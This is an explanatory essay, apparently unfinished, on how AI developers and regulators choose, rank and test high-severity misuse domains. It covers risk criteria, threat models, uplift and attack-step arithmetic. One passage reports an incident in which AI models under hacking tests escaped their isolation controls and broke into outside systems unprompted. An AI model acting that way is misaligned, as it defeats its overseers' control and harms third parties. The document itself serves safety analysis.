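# How AI safety teams choose and test high-severity misuse domains

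## What a high-severity misuse domain is

A high-severity misuse domain is an area where someone could deliberately use an AI system to cause very great harm. Biological weapons are the usual example, and cyberattacks are another. AI developers handle these domains separately from everyday abuse such as spam or cheating in exams. They give each domain its own account of how an attack might unfold, its own tests and its own protections.

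OpenAI (2026) listed "high-severity misuse domains" among the research priorities of its Safety Fellowship, a programme for outside researchers that it announced in April. It did not define the term there, so this section infers the meaning from how developers already treat such areas, starting with what they count as misuse.

### Misuse, accidents and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls this "malicious use". The report distinguishes it from malfunctions, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. If a chatbot invents a dose for a medicine and a patient is hurt by taking it, that is a malfunction, because nobody intended the harm. The report's third class, systemic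 risk, covers harm from the spread of AI through society, such as the loss of jobs.

A model that acts against its developer's wishes is a harder case. Researchers call a model misaligned when it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a serious incident of this sort at the company in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. The models got past the controls that isolated them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The same break-in would have been misuse if a criminal had given that instruction.

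Which protections work depends on whether the harm comes from a malicious user or a misaligned model. Closing an account stops a criminal but not a model acting on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most dangerous model abilities, therefore has two lists of arguments that a release is safe. For a malicious user, OpenAI might show that the model refuses harmful tasks even when the user tries to trick it, that monitors catch the user before the harm grows, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it might show, for example, that the model cannot carry out the task alone or lacks the permissions to act.

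Misuse and misalignment can both involve the same ability. A model that can break into well-defended networks is dangerous if a criminal uses it or if it escapes its controls. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) said the company had strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions from either cause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, still lists misuse and misalignment as separate risks to guard against once a model is public. So a test of hacking skill helps assess both risks, while a test of whether the model refuses a criminal's request mostly helps assess misuse.

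### What makes a domain

A domain combines a kind of harm with the people who might cause it and the skills they would need. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, covers all three. Under "cyber offense", the harm is a large and sophisticated attack, including one on critical systems. The skills include finding weaknesses in software, writing code that exploits them and running attacks at scale. The people are those who could not mount such an attack today and those who already can but would do more damage with help. The entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons follows the same pattern.

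Beginners and experts need different things from a model. A beginner needs help with problems that an expert learned to solve years ago. An expert might want information that no textbook contains, or just help with the workload. A model could help one group a lot and the other very little, so the question "can this model help with a biological attack?" is too vague to test until somebody specifies whom it would help.

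Developers can also treat two domains differently because they require different skills and materials. Nuclear weapons could kill at least as many people as most chemical ones, and the CBRN label groups them together. OpenAI nevertheless tracks biological and chemical capabilities closely and leaves nuclear and radiological ones in a separate category for further research. It does so because building a working nuclear weapon takes secret expertise, special equipment and fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction), and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The size of the possible harm doesn't by itself determine how a developer treats a domain, and OpenAI applies five criteria when it decides what to track.

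These frameworks also include categories that are not misuse domains. For example, OpenAI tracks AI's ability to speed up AI research because progress could become too fast for people to oversee, even if nobody acts maliciously.

### How severe is "severe"?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other protections deal with many of the harms below it. A fraud that empties a family's savings is serious misuse, but it falls far below this threshold.

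The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A cyberattack that cost its victims $5 billion and killed nobody would meet this legal threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's own. OpenAI uses the term "severe harm" in both documents. The stricter meaning, which involves thousands of casualties, is more useful for understanding why a few domains get so much attention, while the lower one matters for what the law requires.

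Neither figure measures how likely the harm is. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of probability and severity, and a domain can rank very high on severity even if few or no real cases have occurred. A company can count spam incidents to see whether its filters work, but developers can't wait for enough deliberately started pandemics to count, so they have to reason from scenarios and from tests of the steps inside them.

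In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach the framework's highest level of cyber ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) outlines changes to safeguards during training and release. OpenAI announced no change to the definition of severe harm.

### Threat models and uplift

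Developers reason from threat models, which are scenarios that describe who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources, and where an AI system could help. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each area it tracks and uses it to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. One of its biological thresholds concerns helping a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the area, create a known threat. A higher threshold concerns helping an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat. Because the people and goals differ, a test built for the novice scenario can miss abilities that matter in the expert scenario.

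An AI system's help matters in a threat model only if the attacker could not easily have got it elsewhere. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other tools available. The standard way to measure it is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have other tools, such as only the internet. Suppose 20 out of 100 beginners manage to repair a bicycle gear with a search engine, and 50 out of another 100 manage it with a chatbot. The uplift is 30 percentage points. If 50 succeed in both groups, there is no uplift in the success rate, even if the chatbot's answers look impressive.

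How risky a model appears depends on what it is compared with. For its novice threshold in biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares the model with a baseline of unlimited access to the tools that existed in 2021, before chatbots became common. Bengio and colleagues define a related idea, marginal risk, as the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new model that only matches last year's could therefore give a great deal of uplift over the 2021 baseline but add almost no marginal risk.

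There are good arguments for both marginal risk and a fixed baseline. Marginal risk captures what a particular release changes. But if each model is compared only with the one before, small increases in risk can add up to a level that nobody would have accepted all at once, and a fixed baseline guards against this.

### Narrow, concrete and operational

One claim about these domains is that the most serious failures are narrow, concrete and operational, meaning that the model gives a specific piece of working help at a step where the attacker would otherwise fail. The three adjectives are easy to confuse, and baking bread is a harmless example that shows how they differ.

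Narrow means a small part of a field. For example, getting dough to rise in a cold kitchen is a narrow problem within baking. A model could be mediocre at baking in general but excellent at this problem, and an average score across all of baking would not show that strength.

A concrete failure is one that somebody can point to in an output or an action. If a chatbot's recipe calls for ten times too much salt, anyone can check the line that contains the mistake. Someone who feels that recipes have become blander since people started asking chatbots for them may be right, but can't point to a single line that proves it.

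Operational help is help that a person can act on in a particular task. For example, a baker gets operational help if they describe dough that hasn't risen and learn what went wrong and what to do in the next hour. An essay on how yeast ferments sugar is an explanation. It might contain the same fact, but the baker would still have to recognise which fact applied.

Diffuse harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news, are the least like the harms described above. No single fake article causes that loss, and there is no particular step that propagandists could not complete without a model. Diffuse harms can still be large, and they can involve misuse, as in deliberate influence campaigns. OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and because the company thought many of the problems needed society-wide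 solutions. OpenAI's legal framework does include harmful manipulation, but it describes the approach as exploratory and relies more on monitoring after release than on testing before it.

One reason to test the claim is that developers prefer to track harms they can measure in a model's outputs, and these tend to be concrete. Their lists would therefore be full of narrow, concrete failures whether or not those were the worst ones.

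OpenAI's risk tiers for CBRN weapons only partly follow a progression from explanation to operational help. In the lowest tier, a model may give general information that only an expert could act on. In the middle tier, it gives a novice something close to a conversation with a specialist, good enough to solve problems as they come up. But the lowest tier also includes step-by-step guidance and fixes for common failures, which are already operational help. The two tiers differ in whether the help is enough for a novice to complete the whole process. The highest tier includes the discovery of new agents by experts, where a scientific idea might matter more than a fix for a failed procedure.

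The claim therefore requires evidence that practical help changes who succeeds, and does so at the steps where most attempts would otherwise fail. Alarming examples of such help are not enough. Trials in which people got detailed practical help and did no better would count against the claim, as would attacks in which the model mainly contributed a general idea or a plan.

### Dual-use knowledge and the two refusal errors

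Much of this trouble arises because most dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses. Knowledge and tools that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends are called dual-use, and cybersecurity is the clearest example. OpenAI points out that the abilities that let defenders find and fix weaknesses can also help attackers exploit them. A company may hire people to break into its own network so that it can fix the weaknesses they find, and until those fixes begin, their work can look much like an attacker's.

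A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that sort requests or answers into safe and unsafe), watch for suspicious patterns across conversations, or restrict a powerful model to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. These measures can reduce risk without making the model less capable, which matters when the same capability protects hospitals and banks. Developers combine several safeguards because each fails in different ways.

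A model can under-refuse, by answering a request it should decline, or over-refuse, by declining a request it should answer. Writing a working attack on a stranger's server is under-refusal. Declining to tell a system administrator whether a known flaw affects their own server is over-refusal, and the flaw may go unfixed as a result. If nothing else changes, a stricter line reduces under-refusal but increases over-refusal, and a model that refused everything would never under-refuse but would be useless.

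Better training can make a model handle unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improves on its predecessor in both respects, including in severe cases where no single request is openly harmful and the danger is clear only from the wider context. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can be stricter with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, refusing them some dual-use requests that it would answer for others.

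## How developers and regulators choose which domains come first

No developer can write a threat model, build tests and design protections for every way people might abuse a model, so each has to pick a few areas. Under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI tracks an area of ability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI tests every frontier model in those areas before release and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold.

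Other companies and regulators have drawn up similar lists using other methods. They mostly agree about biological weapons and cyberattacks but disagree about nuclear weapons and manipulation.

### OpenAI's five criteria

A risk is plausible if somebody can trace a causal path from the AI system's help to the severe harm. This is a low bar, because the path needn't be likely or have a precedent. OpenAI says that new risks may call for safeguards against harms that have never occurred. The criterion mainly rules out concerns for which nobody has described a path. For example, "AI will make terrorism worse" is too vague to pass until somebody specifies who the terrorists are, what they are trying to do and where the model helps them.

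A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests whose results closely track the potential for harm. A chemistry quiz is easy to mark, for example, but a high score might be weak evidence that the model could help someone in a real laboratory. The criterion excludes harms that depend mostly on circumstances outside the model, such as how divided a society already is, and areas where testers cannot check whether an answer is right.

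To count as severe, an area needs at least one plausible scenario that meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The rest of the area can be ordinary crime, as most hacking is. Common harms do not easily qualify on volume alone. If a chatbot helped fraudsters take $2,000 from each victim, they would need 100 million victims to do $200 billion of damage, which is about the smallest loss that meets the definition.

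An outcome meets the "net new" criterion if it could not happen, as described, with tools from around 2021 and without frontier AI. OpenAI adds that the description can include the scale, the attacker and the cost. An attack that trained specialists could already carry out is therefore net new if a beginner can now manage it, or if one person can now repeat it a thousand times. The criterion excludes only harms that the same people could already cause at the same scale and cost.

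Whether a harm counts as new depends a lot on how it is described. Forging a document is an old harm, but "one person forges ten thousand convincing documents in an afternoon" describes something arguably new, although the crime is the same. Someone who wants a risk on the list can often find a description that passes, so this criterion probably excludes fewer risks than it appears to.

Finally, the harm has to be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people suffer it at once or no feasible measure can prevent it once events are under way. An attack that shuts down a power grid does its damage immediately. A pandemic takes weeks to spread, but it can qualify because there may be no practical way to stop it. Slow harms that leave people time to respond do not qualify. Slow harms that turn out to be irreversible are harder to classify, because people may only recognise afterwards when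 a remedy stopped being possible.

These criteria determine whether an area qualifies, but they don't rank the areas that do. OpenAI does set priorities within an area. It puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the biological results as the indicator for both.

The criteria also allow for judgement. OpenAI says it "may decide" to monitor a capability after a broad assessment that draws on its own research and on academics, industry bodies, the US government and the law. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, approves the threat models.

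### What passed in April 2025 and what did not

OpenAI tracks two misuse domains, one for biological and chemical capabilities and one for cybersecurity. Its descriptions of the risks show roughly why it chose them, although it did not publish a judgment on each criterion for each domain.

In biology and chemistry, the new risk comes from novice attackers. OpenAI is concerned that helping them would make terror attacks by non-state groups more likely and more frequent. In the extreme case, an expert could create a new agent that kills millions of people, and society would have few protections against it. That scenario easily meets the standard for severity and comes close to being irremediable in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI could also claim that the risk was measurable, because it already had tests written by specialists for each stage from the first idea to the release of an agent.

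In cybersecurity, AI mostly adds scale. Criminals already break into networks, but the need for skilled labour limits how many they can attack. OpenAI feared that a model that removed this limit would multiply existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Victims can repair much of the damage from a cyberattack, so cybersecurity fits the "irremediable" criterion less well than biology does. It can still meet that criterion, because an attack on a hospital or a factory can do severe harm immediately.

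OpenAI made nuclear and radiological capabilities a research category, a group for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all of its criteria. For these, it has committed to improving the threat models, working on ways to measure the capabilities, and publishing summaries where it can. OpenAI does not say which criterion nuclear risk failed. The most likely one is measurability, because much of the subject is classified. A company without access to the classified information may be unable to judge whether a model's answer about weapon design is dangerous or simply wrong.

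A second reason is that a domain's danger depends partly on whether information can solve its hardest step. If a group's main obstacle is physical, such as a lack of fissile material, better advice may not change the outcome much, and the path from the model's help to the harm is harder to trace.

After the change, OpenAI continued to build safeguards against requests for help with nuclear and radiological weapons and to test whether its models refused them. But it stopped regularly measuring how capable the models were in this area against a threshold that triggers stronger protection. OpenAI said it would give nuclear research priority over radiological research because the possible harm was greater, and would consult the US government about both.

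OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework when it released the new version, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company now addresses persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including covert influence campaigns.

OpenAI's stated reason, that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, is easy to accept for a typical influence campaign but harder to accept for the worst case. The severity criterion requires only one plausible scenario, and a campaign that helped to start a war or a massacre would kill thousands of people. OpenAI might reply that nobody can confidently trace such an event to a model's abilities, or that the same governments could have run the campaign without AI. Those arguments are reasonable, but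 they concern plausibility, measurability and novelty rather than severity, and OpenAI's one-sentence explanation did not include them.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Most of the framework dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By early December OpenAI had not published the promised new version, so the criteria and categories from April 2025 are still current.

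In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, the higher of its two capability thresholds. But on 1 September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, a judgement it made under the old version of the framework. At the end of that month, it was still working on a framework for its newer training practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its early guidelines for showing that a training run is safe.

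OpenAI's publications so far suggest that the rewrite will change when safeguards apply more than which domains they cover. OpenAI proposed no new domain or criterion in its August announcement.

OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk covers the same two severe misuse domains as before, cyber and biological, and adds copying a model, a kind of abuse that the 2025 categories did not cover. A Japanese news site describes the measures in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When OpenAI's staff use a new model before its release, classifiers guard against cyberattacks and against help with biological weapons, in the same configuration that the public gets. After release, investigators look for users involved in cyber misuse, biological misuse or attempts to copy the model, and for misaligned behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI also reserves some stronger abilities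 for vetted experts, through one programme for cyber defence and another for the life sciences.

### Other routes to a list

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, and OpenAI credits it in a footnote as an influence on its own criteria. Meta starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. It then works out scenarios that could lead to them and considers whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. An outcome belongs in the framework if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

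Meta's criteria match OpenAI's, except that Meta did not require the risk to be measurable. Meta still chose cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, which is evidence that developers did not choose these two domains only because they are easy to test. However, Meta defined the cyber domain differently. Its list of catastrophic outcomes includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, which OpenAI's framework does not single out.

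The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that does AI research. Anthropic was investigating cyber operations but had set no formal threshold for them. It had also considered persuasion but left it out because it thought researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough. This reason is more provisional than OpenAI's, because it would no longer apply if the research improved.

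In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattack. The new threshold concerns models that could cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind described this part of its work as exploratory.

In the European Union, companies can't freely choose which domains to assess. The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a developer can show that it complies by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Signatories must assess the risks of CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and must also look for other risks.

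Manipulation probably appears on the European list because the law covers more kinds of harm. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes damage to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, as well as to health and safety. A scale of deaths and dollars could miss a rigged election, which might kill nobody and have no meaningful dollar value, but it would still be a serious harm under a law that protects democratic rights.

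OpenAI therefore has two lists. When it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The Frontier Governance Framework restores persuasion as "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated attempts to distort public opinion.

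OpenAI treats manipulation, the restored domain, less thoroughly than the others. It sets three risk tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and says it estimates the probability and severity of harm in all three areas. It does neither for manipulation. A regulator can add a domain to a company's list without the company having a good test for it.

Smaller developers may take their list of domains directly from the rules. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, released a template for a company safety framework, with example wording and blanks to fill in. METR based the template mainly on the European code and said it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company that fills in the blanks may satisfy a regulator without having thought much about which harms its own models make possible.

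California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk by both size and type. The types include expert-level help with CBRN weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Manipulation is not among them. Because the cyber clause mainly covers autonomous action, it applies less clearly to a criminal who directs a model step by step.

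*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is draft voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. It advises developers to work out for themselves who might misuse a model and how. The second draft, from January 2025, has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. NIST's examples of misuse also include sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Both can devastate a person's life, but neither would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

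The table shows how the lists treat four misuse domains. It omits risks that don't require a malicious user, as well as the NIST draft, which gives advice on making a list.

| List | Biological and chemical | Nuclear and radiological | Cyberattack | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Tracked | Research category | Tracked | Removed |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Three tiers | Named, still under study | Three tiers | Named, no tiers |
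| Meta (February 2025) | Included | Absent | Included, with large-scale fraud | Absent |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Threshold | Threshold | Under investigation | Absent |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Exploratory threshold |
| EU code (July 2025) | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| California law (2025) | Included | Included | Included if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Absent |

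All seven lists include biological and chemical weapons and some form of cyberattack. Because the lists influenced one another, this agreement is much weaker evidence than if seven teams had reached it separately. OpenAI borrowed from Meta's criteria, modelled some of its reporting on Anthropic's policy, and says that its legal framework draws on an earlier METR proposal.

OpenAI's legal framework has a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, but the company builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical ones.

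### Asking experts to rank severity

Another way to set priorities is to ask many experts how severe each risk is. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* shows the results of such a survey in an interactive chart. The experts rated each risk under "business as usual", where current practice continues, and under "pragmatic mitigations", where people take realistic steps to reduce the risk. By default, the chart ranks risks by the share of experts who chose "catastrophic" under business as usual, but readers can switch to the average severity on a scale from 1 to 5.

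Ranking risks by the share of experts who rate them catastrophic can reverse the order given by their average scores. Suppose 30% of experts rate one risk as catastrophic, which scores 5, and the other 70% give it the lowest score of 1. Its average is 2.2. If every expert gives a second risk a 3, that risk has the higher average, even though nobody rates it as catastrophic. The share of catastrophic ratings suits a developer that wants to prevent the worst outcomes, as OpenAI does, while the average suits a government that has to divide its attention across all kinds of harm.

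MIT also calculates how much mitigation lowers the average severity of each risk. OpenAI's criteria cover whether harm can be repaired afterward, but not how much a developer's efforts beforehand would reduce it. Even an extremely dangerous domain could be a poor place to assign an extra safety researcher if the company's safeguards can barely affect the risk.

A survey has an advantage over a company's own assessment because the people ranking the risks don't have to sell the model. It also covers risks that a company might never consider. But the ratings are opinions about broad categories of events, most of which have not happened. An expert who rates weapons risk as catastrophic has not identified who would cause the harm, which step they would need help with, or what kind of help would make the difference. A developer would still need a threat model with those details before it could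 test anything.

### Disputes over how developers choose

An obvious objection to the measurability criterion is that a company that tracks only what it can measure may miss the worst dangers. OpenAI partly addresses this with its research categories, which keep risks without good tests on its agenda. Those risks can move to the tracked list once the tests improve. The criterion also has a practical basis, because OpenAI requires stronger safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, and it can't tell when that happens in a domain where it has no useful test.

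Sorting risks into tracked and untracked categories only partly addresses dangers that are hard to measure, because the two groups carry such different obligations. A tracked category can stop a release. For nuclear and radiological risk, which is untracked, OpenAI lists heightened safeguards as a "potential response", in consultation with the government. A hard-to-measure danger could therefore grow for years while researchers look for a test. OpenAI could make wider use of a precaution it already takes. Its legal framework says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If OpenAI applied the same caution to choosing domains, it would track a severe risk until somebody showed that the risk didn't belong on the list.

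Two of OpenAI's other criteria also favour concrete harms, as measurability does. A plausible risk needs an identifiable causal path, and an instantaneous one causes visible damage quickly. A gradual loss of trust would not easily meet either criterion, even if OpenAI could measure it perfectly. OpenAI's list is therefore not evidence that the worst failures are concrete.

The high bar for severity can also exclude smaller harms that add up because they are frequent. An attack that would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year causes an average of one death a year. A form of misuse that reliably kills 50 people a year is fifty times worse by that measure, but only the attack would meet OpenAI's definition.

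Developers reply that averages are a poor guide to disasters that a society might not recover from, and that nobody knows the probability well enough to calculate the average anyway. They also say that other policies handle the smaller harms. For example, the usage rules on persuasion remained after the subject was removed from the framework. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the company ignores such harms, but it is less reassuring about what would happen if a model became much better at causing them. Under the framework, a jump in a tracked ability triggers a review and may delay the release, but the announcement about persuasion contained no similar trigger.

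Independent researchers have found that the weakness extends well beyond OpenAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for identifying risks, the part most relevant to choosing domains, was 16%.

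The scores were low partly because companies did not specify how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues think a company should express this limit as a combination of probability and severity, so that outsiders can check whether its thresholds make sense. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this. In their frameworks, they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

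OpenAI quantifies severity in deaths and damage, but its five criteria don't include likelihood. Its legal framework describes what a model can do at each tier without publishing the probability estimates. An outsider therefore can't tell whether biology comes first because an attack is fairly likely or because it would be so severe. Quantitative risk models, which assign probabilities to the steps of an attack, are one attempt to fill this gap.

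Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to find risks that nobody had identified before. Their frameworks start from preset categories such as CBRN and cyber offence, with no obvious way to add a danger outside them. Conventional weapons, for example, are a recently recorded area of misuse, but no list in the table has a separate category for them. Stelling and colleagues suggest open-ended testing, in which people explore a model without being told which harm to look for. Such testing is less precise than testing based on a threat model, but it may reveal risks that nobody expected.

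Stelling and colleagues based these scores on written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. They also checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. The low scores show that outsiders can't rely on the documents, but a company that scored 18% may do more than 18% of what it should.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) criticises the framework more harshly. It analyses how strongly the framework's text pushes OpenAI towards or away from particular actions. Its central finding is that the framework "requests" the evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and does not "demand" the evaluation of any. OpenAI says it will run certain tests, but nothing in the framework forces it to.

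The complaint about the small number of risks is the weaker half of the criticism. OpenAI meant the list to be short, and counting treats every risk as equal, when a few categories might account for much of the possible harm or very little of it. One of the supporting examples is also out of date. The analysis criticises OpenAI for releasing its o1 model with a "medium" rating for persuasion, but that rating came from the earlier version of the framework. The 2025 version dropped both the medium level and the persuasion category. The example does show that OpenAI once measured an ability that its own rules no longer require it to measure.

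The complaint about force is harder to answer because a company wrote the criteria, applies them to its own products and can change them. Legislators have started to close this gap. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. However, OpenAI submits its Frontier Governance Framework under this law, and the five criteria are in its other framework.

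## Breaking a harm into steps to find where AI help matters

A threat model describes how an AI system's help could lead to severe harm, in enough detail for other people to check. Analysts specify the attacker's identity, goals, skills, money and equipment, and the steps the attacker must complete. The analysts can then estimate the chance of success at each step and the damage if every step succeeds.

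The steps matter because an AI system can be very good at one part of an attack and still barely change the outcome. For example, excellent help with planning does little for an attacker who almost always fails at a later step.

### Choosing a scenario

Two 2025 papers from the research group SaferAI explain in detail how to do this with numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues) describes a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues) applies it to cyberattacks.

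Each scenario combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. The actors range from hobbyists to the most capable state hackers, on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The targets include banks, hospitals and power companies. There were 560 combinations, too many to model, so the researchers kept nine. They preferred attacks that were already common and dropped unrealistic pairings, such as a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure. They also dropped near-duplicates and scenarios where they expected AI to make a negligible difference.

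In one of the nine, a criminal group in the middle of the RAND scale attacks a small company. The group breaks in through a flaw in the company's internet-facing software, copies its data, locks the originals and demands a ransom.

The analysts also have to decide how finely to divide the attack. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, and they make it clearer which parts are hard. But if the steps are too small, the experts may each imagine a different attack, and their combined estimates may not describe any possible attack. Broad steps, such as getting into a network, also let experts allow for methods that nobody listed.

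### Two published lists of stages

OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, includes test questions on all five. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adapts the list into six stages, with a separate one for evading detection, and classifies each by its main obstacle. For ideation, that is mostly information. The other stages depend more on materials, practical skill or getting past institutions, so a chatbot that mainly supplies information would help with them less.

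For cyberattacks, many analysts use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods by their immediate aims, called "tactics". The SaferAI researchers used the 14 tactics in the catalogue at the time. Two of them, reconnaissance and resource development, are preparation. Initial access means getting into the network, and execution means running harmful code there. The attacker may then try to keep that access (persistence), gain more control (privilege escalation), avoid being noticed (defense evasion) and steal passwords (credential access). Discovery means exploring the network, and lateral movement means spreading from one computer to others. Collection means gathering data, command and control means directing the compromised computers from outside, and exfiltration means taking data out. The last tactic, impact, is the damage itself. The April 2026 version split defense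 evasion into stealth and defense impairment, so the catalogue now has 15 tactics (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

The tactics are only roughly in order, and an attacker may skip, repeat or reorder them. The phishing scenario, in which criminals trick people by email, has no lateral movement, for example. Murray and colleagues therefore chose the tactics separately for each scenario and kept only those whose failure would clearly ruin the attack.

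### The arithmetic

The expected harm in a year is the average harm that a threat model predicts. It is the product of four numbers:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In the simplest version, the attacker must complete every step, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Burglary is a simple example, with invented numbers. Suppose 100 burglars each make two attempts a year, and a successful burglary costs the victim $10,000. To succeed, a burglar must choose an empty house (with a 0.9 chance of success), get past the lock (0.2), find the valuables (0.5), leave unseen (0.8) and sell the goods (0.9). The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.065. Over 200 attempts, the expected harm is about $130,000 a year.

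Now suppose an AI system gives burglars perfect advice on which house to choose. The chance of success rises only to 0.072, and the expected harm rises to $144,000. If the system instead doubles the chance of getting past the lock, from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of success rises to 0.13 and the expected harm to about $259,000. Most burglars still fail at the lock, but this help adds far more expected harm than perfect advice about houses.

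If AI help raises one step's chance of success from 20% to 40%, it doubles the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, whatever the chances of the other steps. Because no chance can exceed 100%, help with that step can raise the total at most fivefold, and help with a step that already succeeds 90% of the time can raise it by at most 11%.

### Bottlenecks

Getting past the lock is the bottleneck in this example, the step where most attempts would fail without help. Burglars have the most room to improve at this step, but an AI system may not be able to help them with it. A system that couldn't help with locks but could always find the valuables would still double the burglars' success rate. Analysts therefore need to know both where attackers fail and where AI can help them.

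A step that usually works can still hold attackers back if it takes a lot of time or other resources. Murray and colleagues describe an alternative method, by Rodriguez and colleagues, that counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources. If a burglar spends three weeks watching houses before choosing one, that step is a bottleneck by this measure, despite its 90% success rate. An AI system that cut the three weeks to an hour would barely change the chance that an attempt succeeds, but it would let the burglar make many more attempts.

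OpenAI uses both ideas. Its lower cyber threshold covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which mainly concerns the labour that limits how many attacks criminals can carry out. In biology, OpenAI is more concerned with skill. It hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks for novices is learning laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge (skill learned by practice) and fixing failed procedures. For experts who want to create a new threat, it thinks an important bottleneck is designing the pathogen. OpenAI uses these informed guesses about where attackers would fail to choose its tests.

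The multiplication gives a good theoretical reason to worry about narrow, practical help at the step that stops nearly everyone. But it assumes a fixed route and a fixed number of attackers, and real attackers have more options.

### What the simple model leaves out

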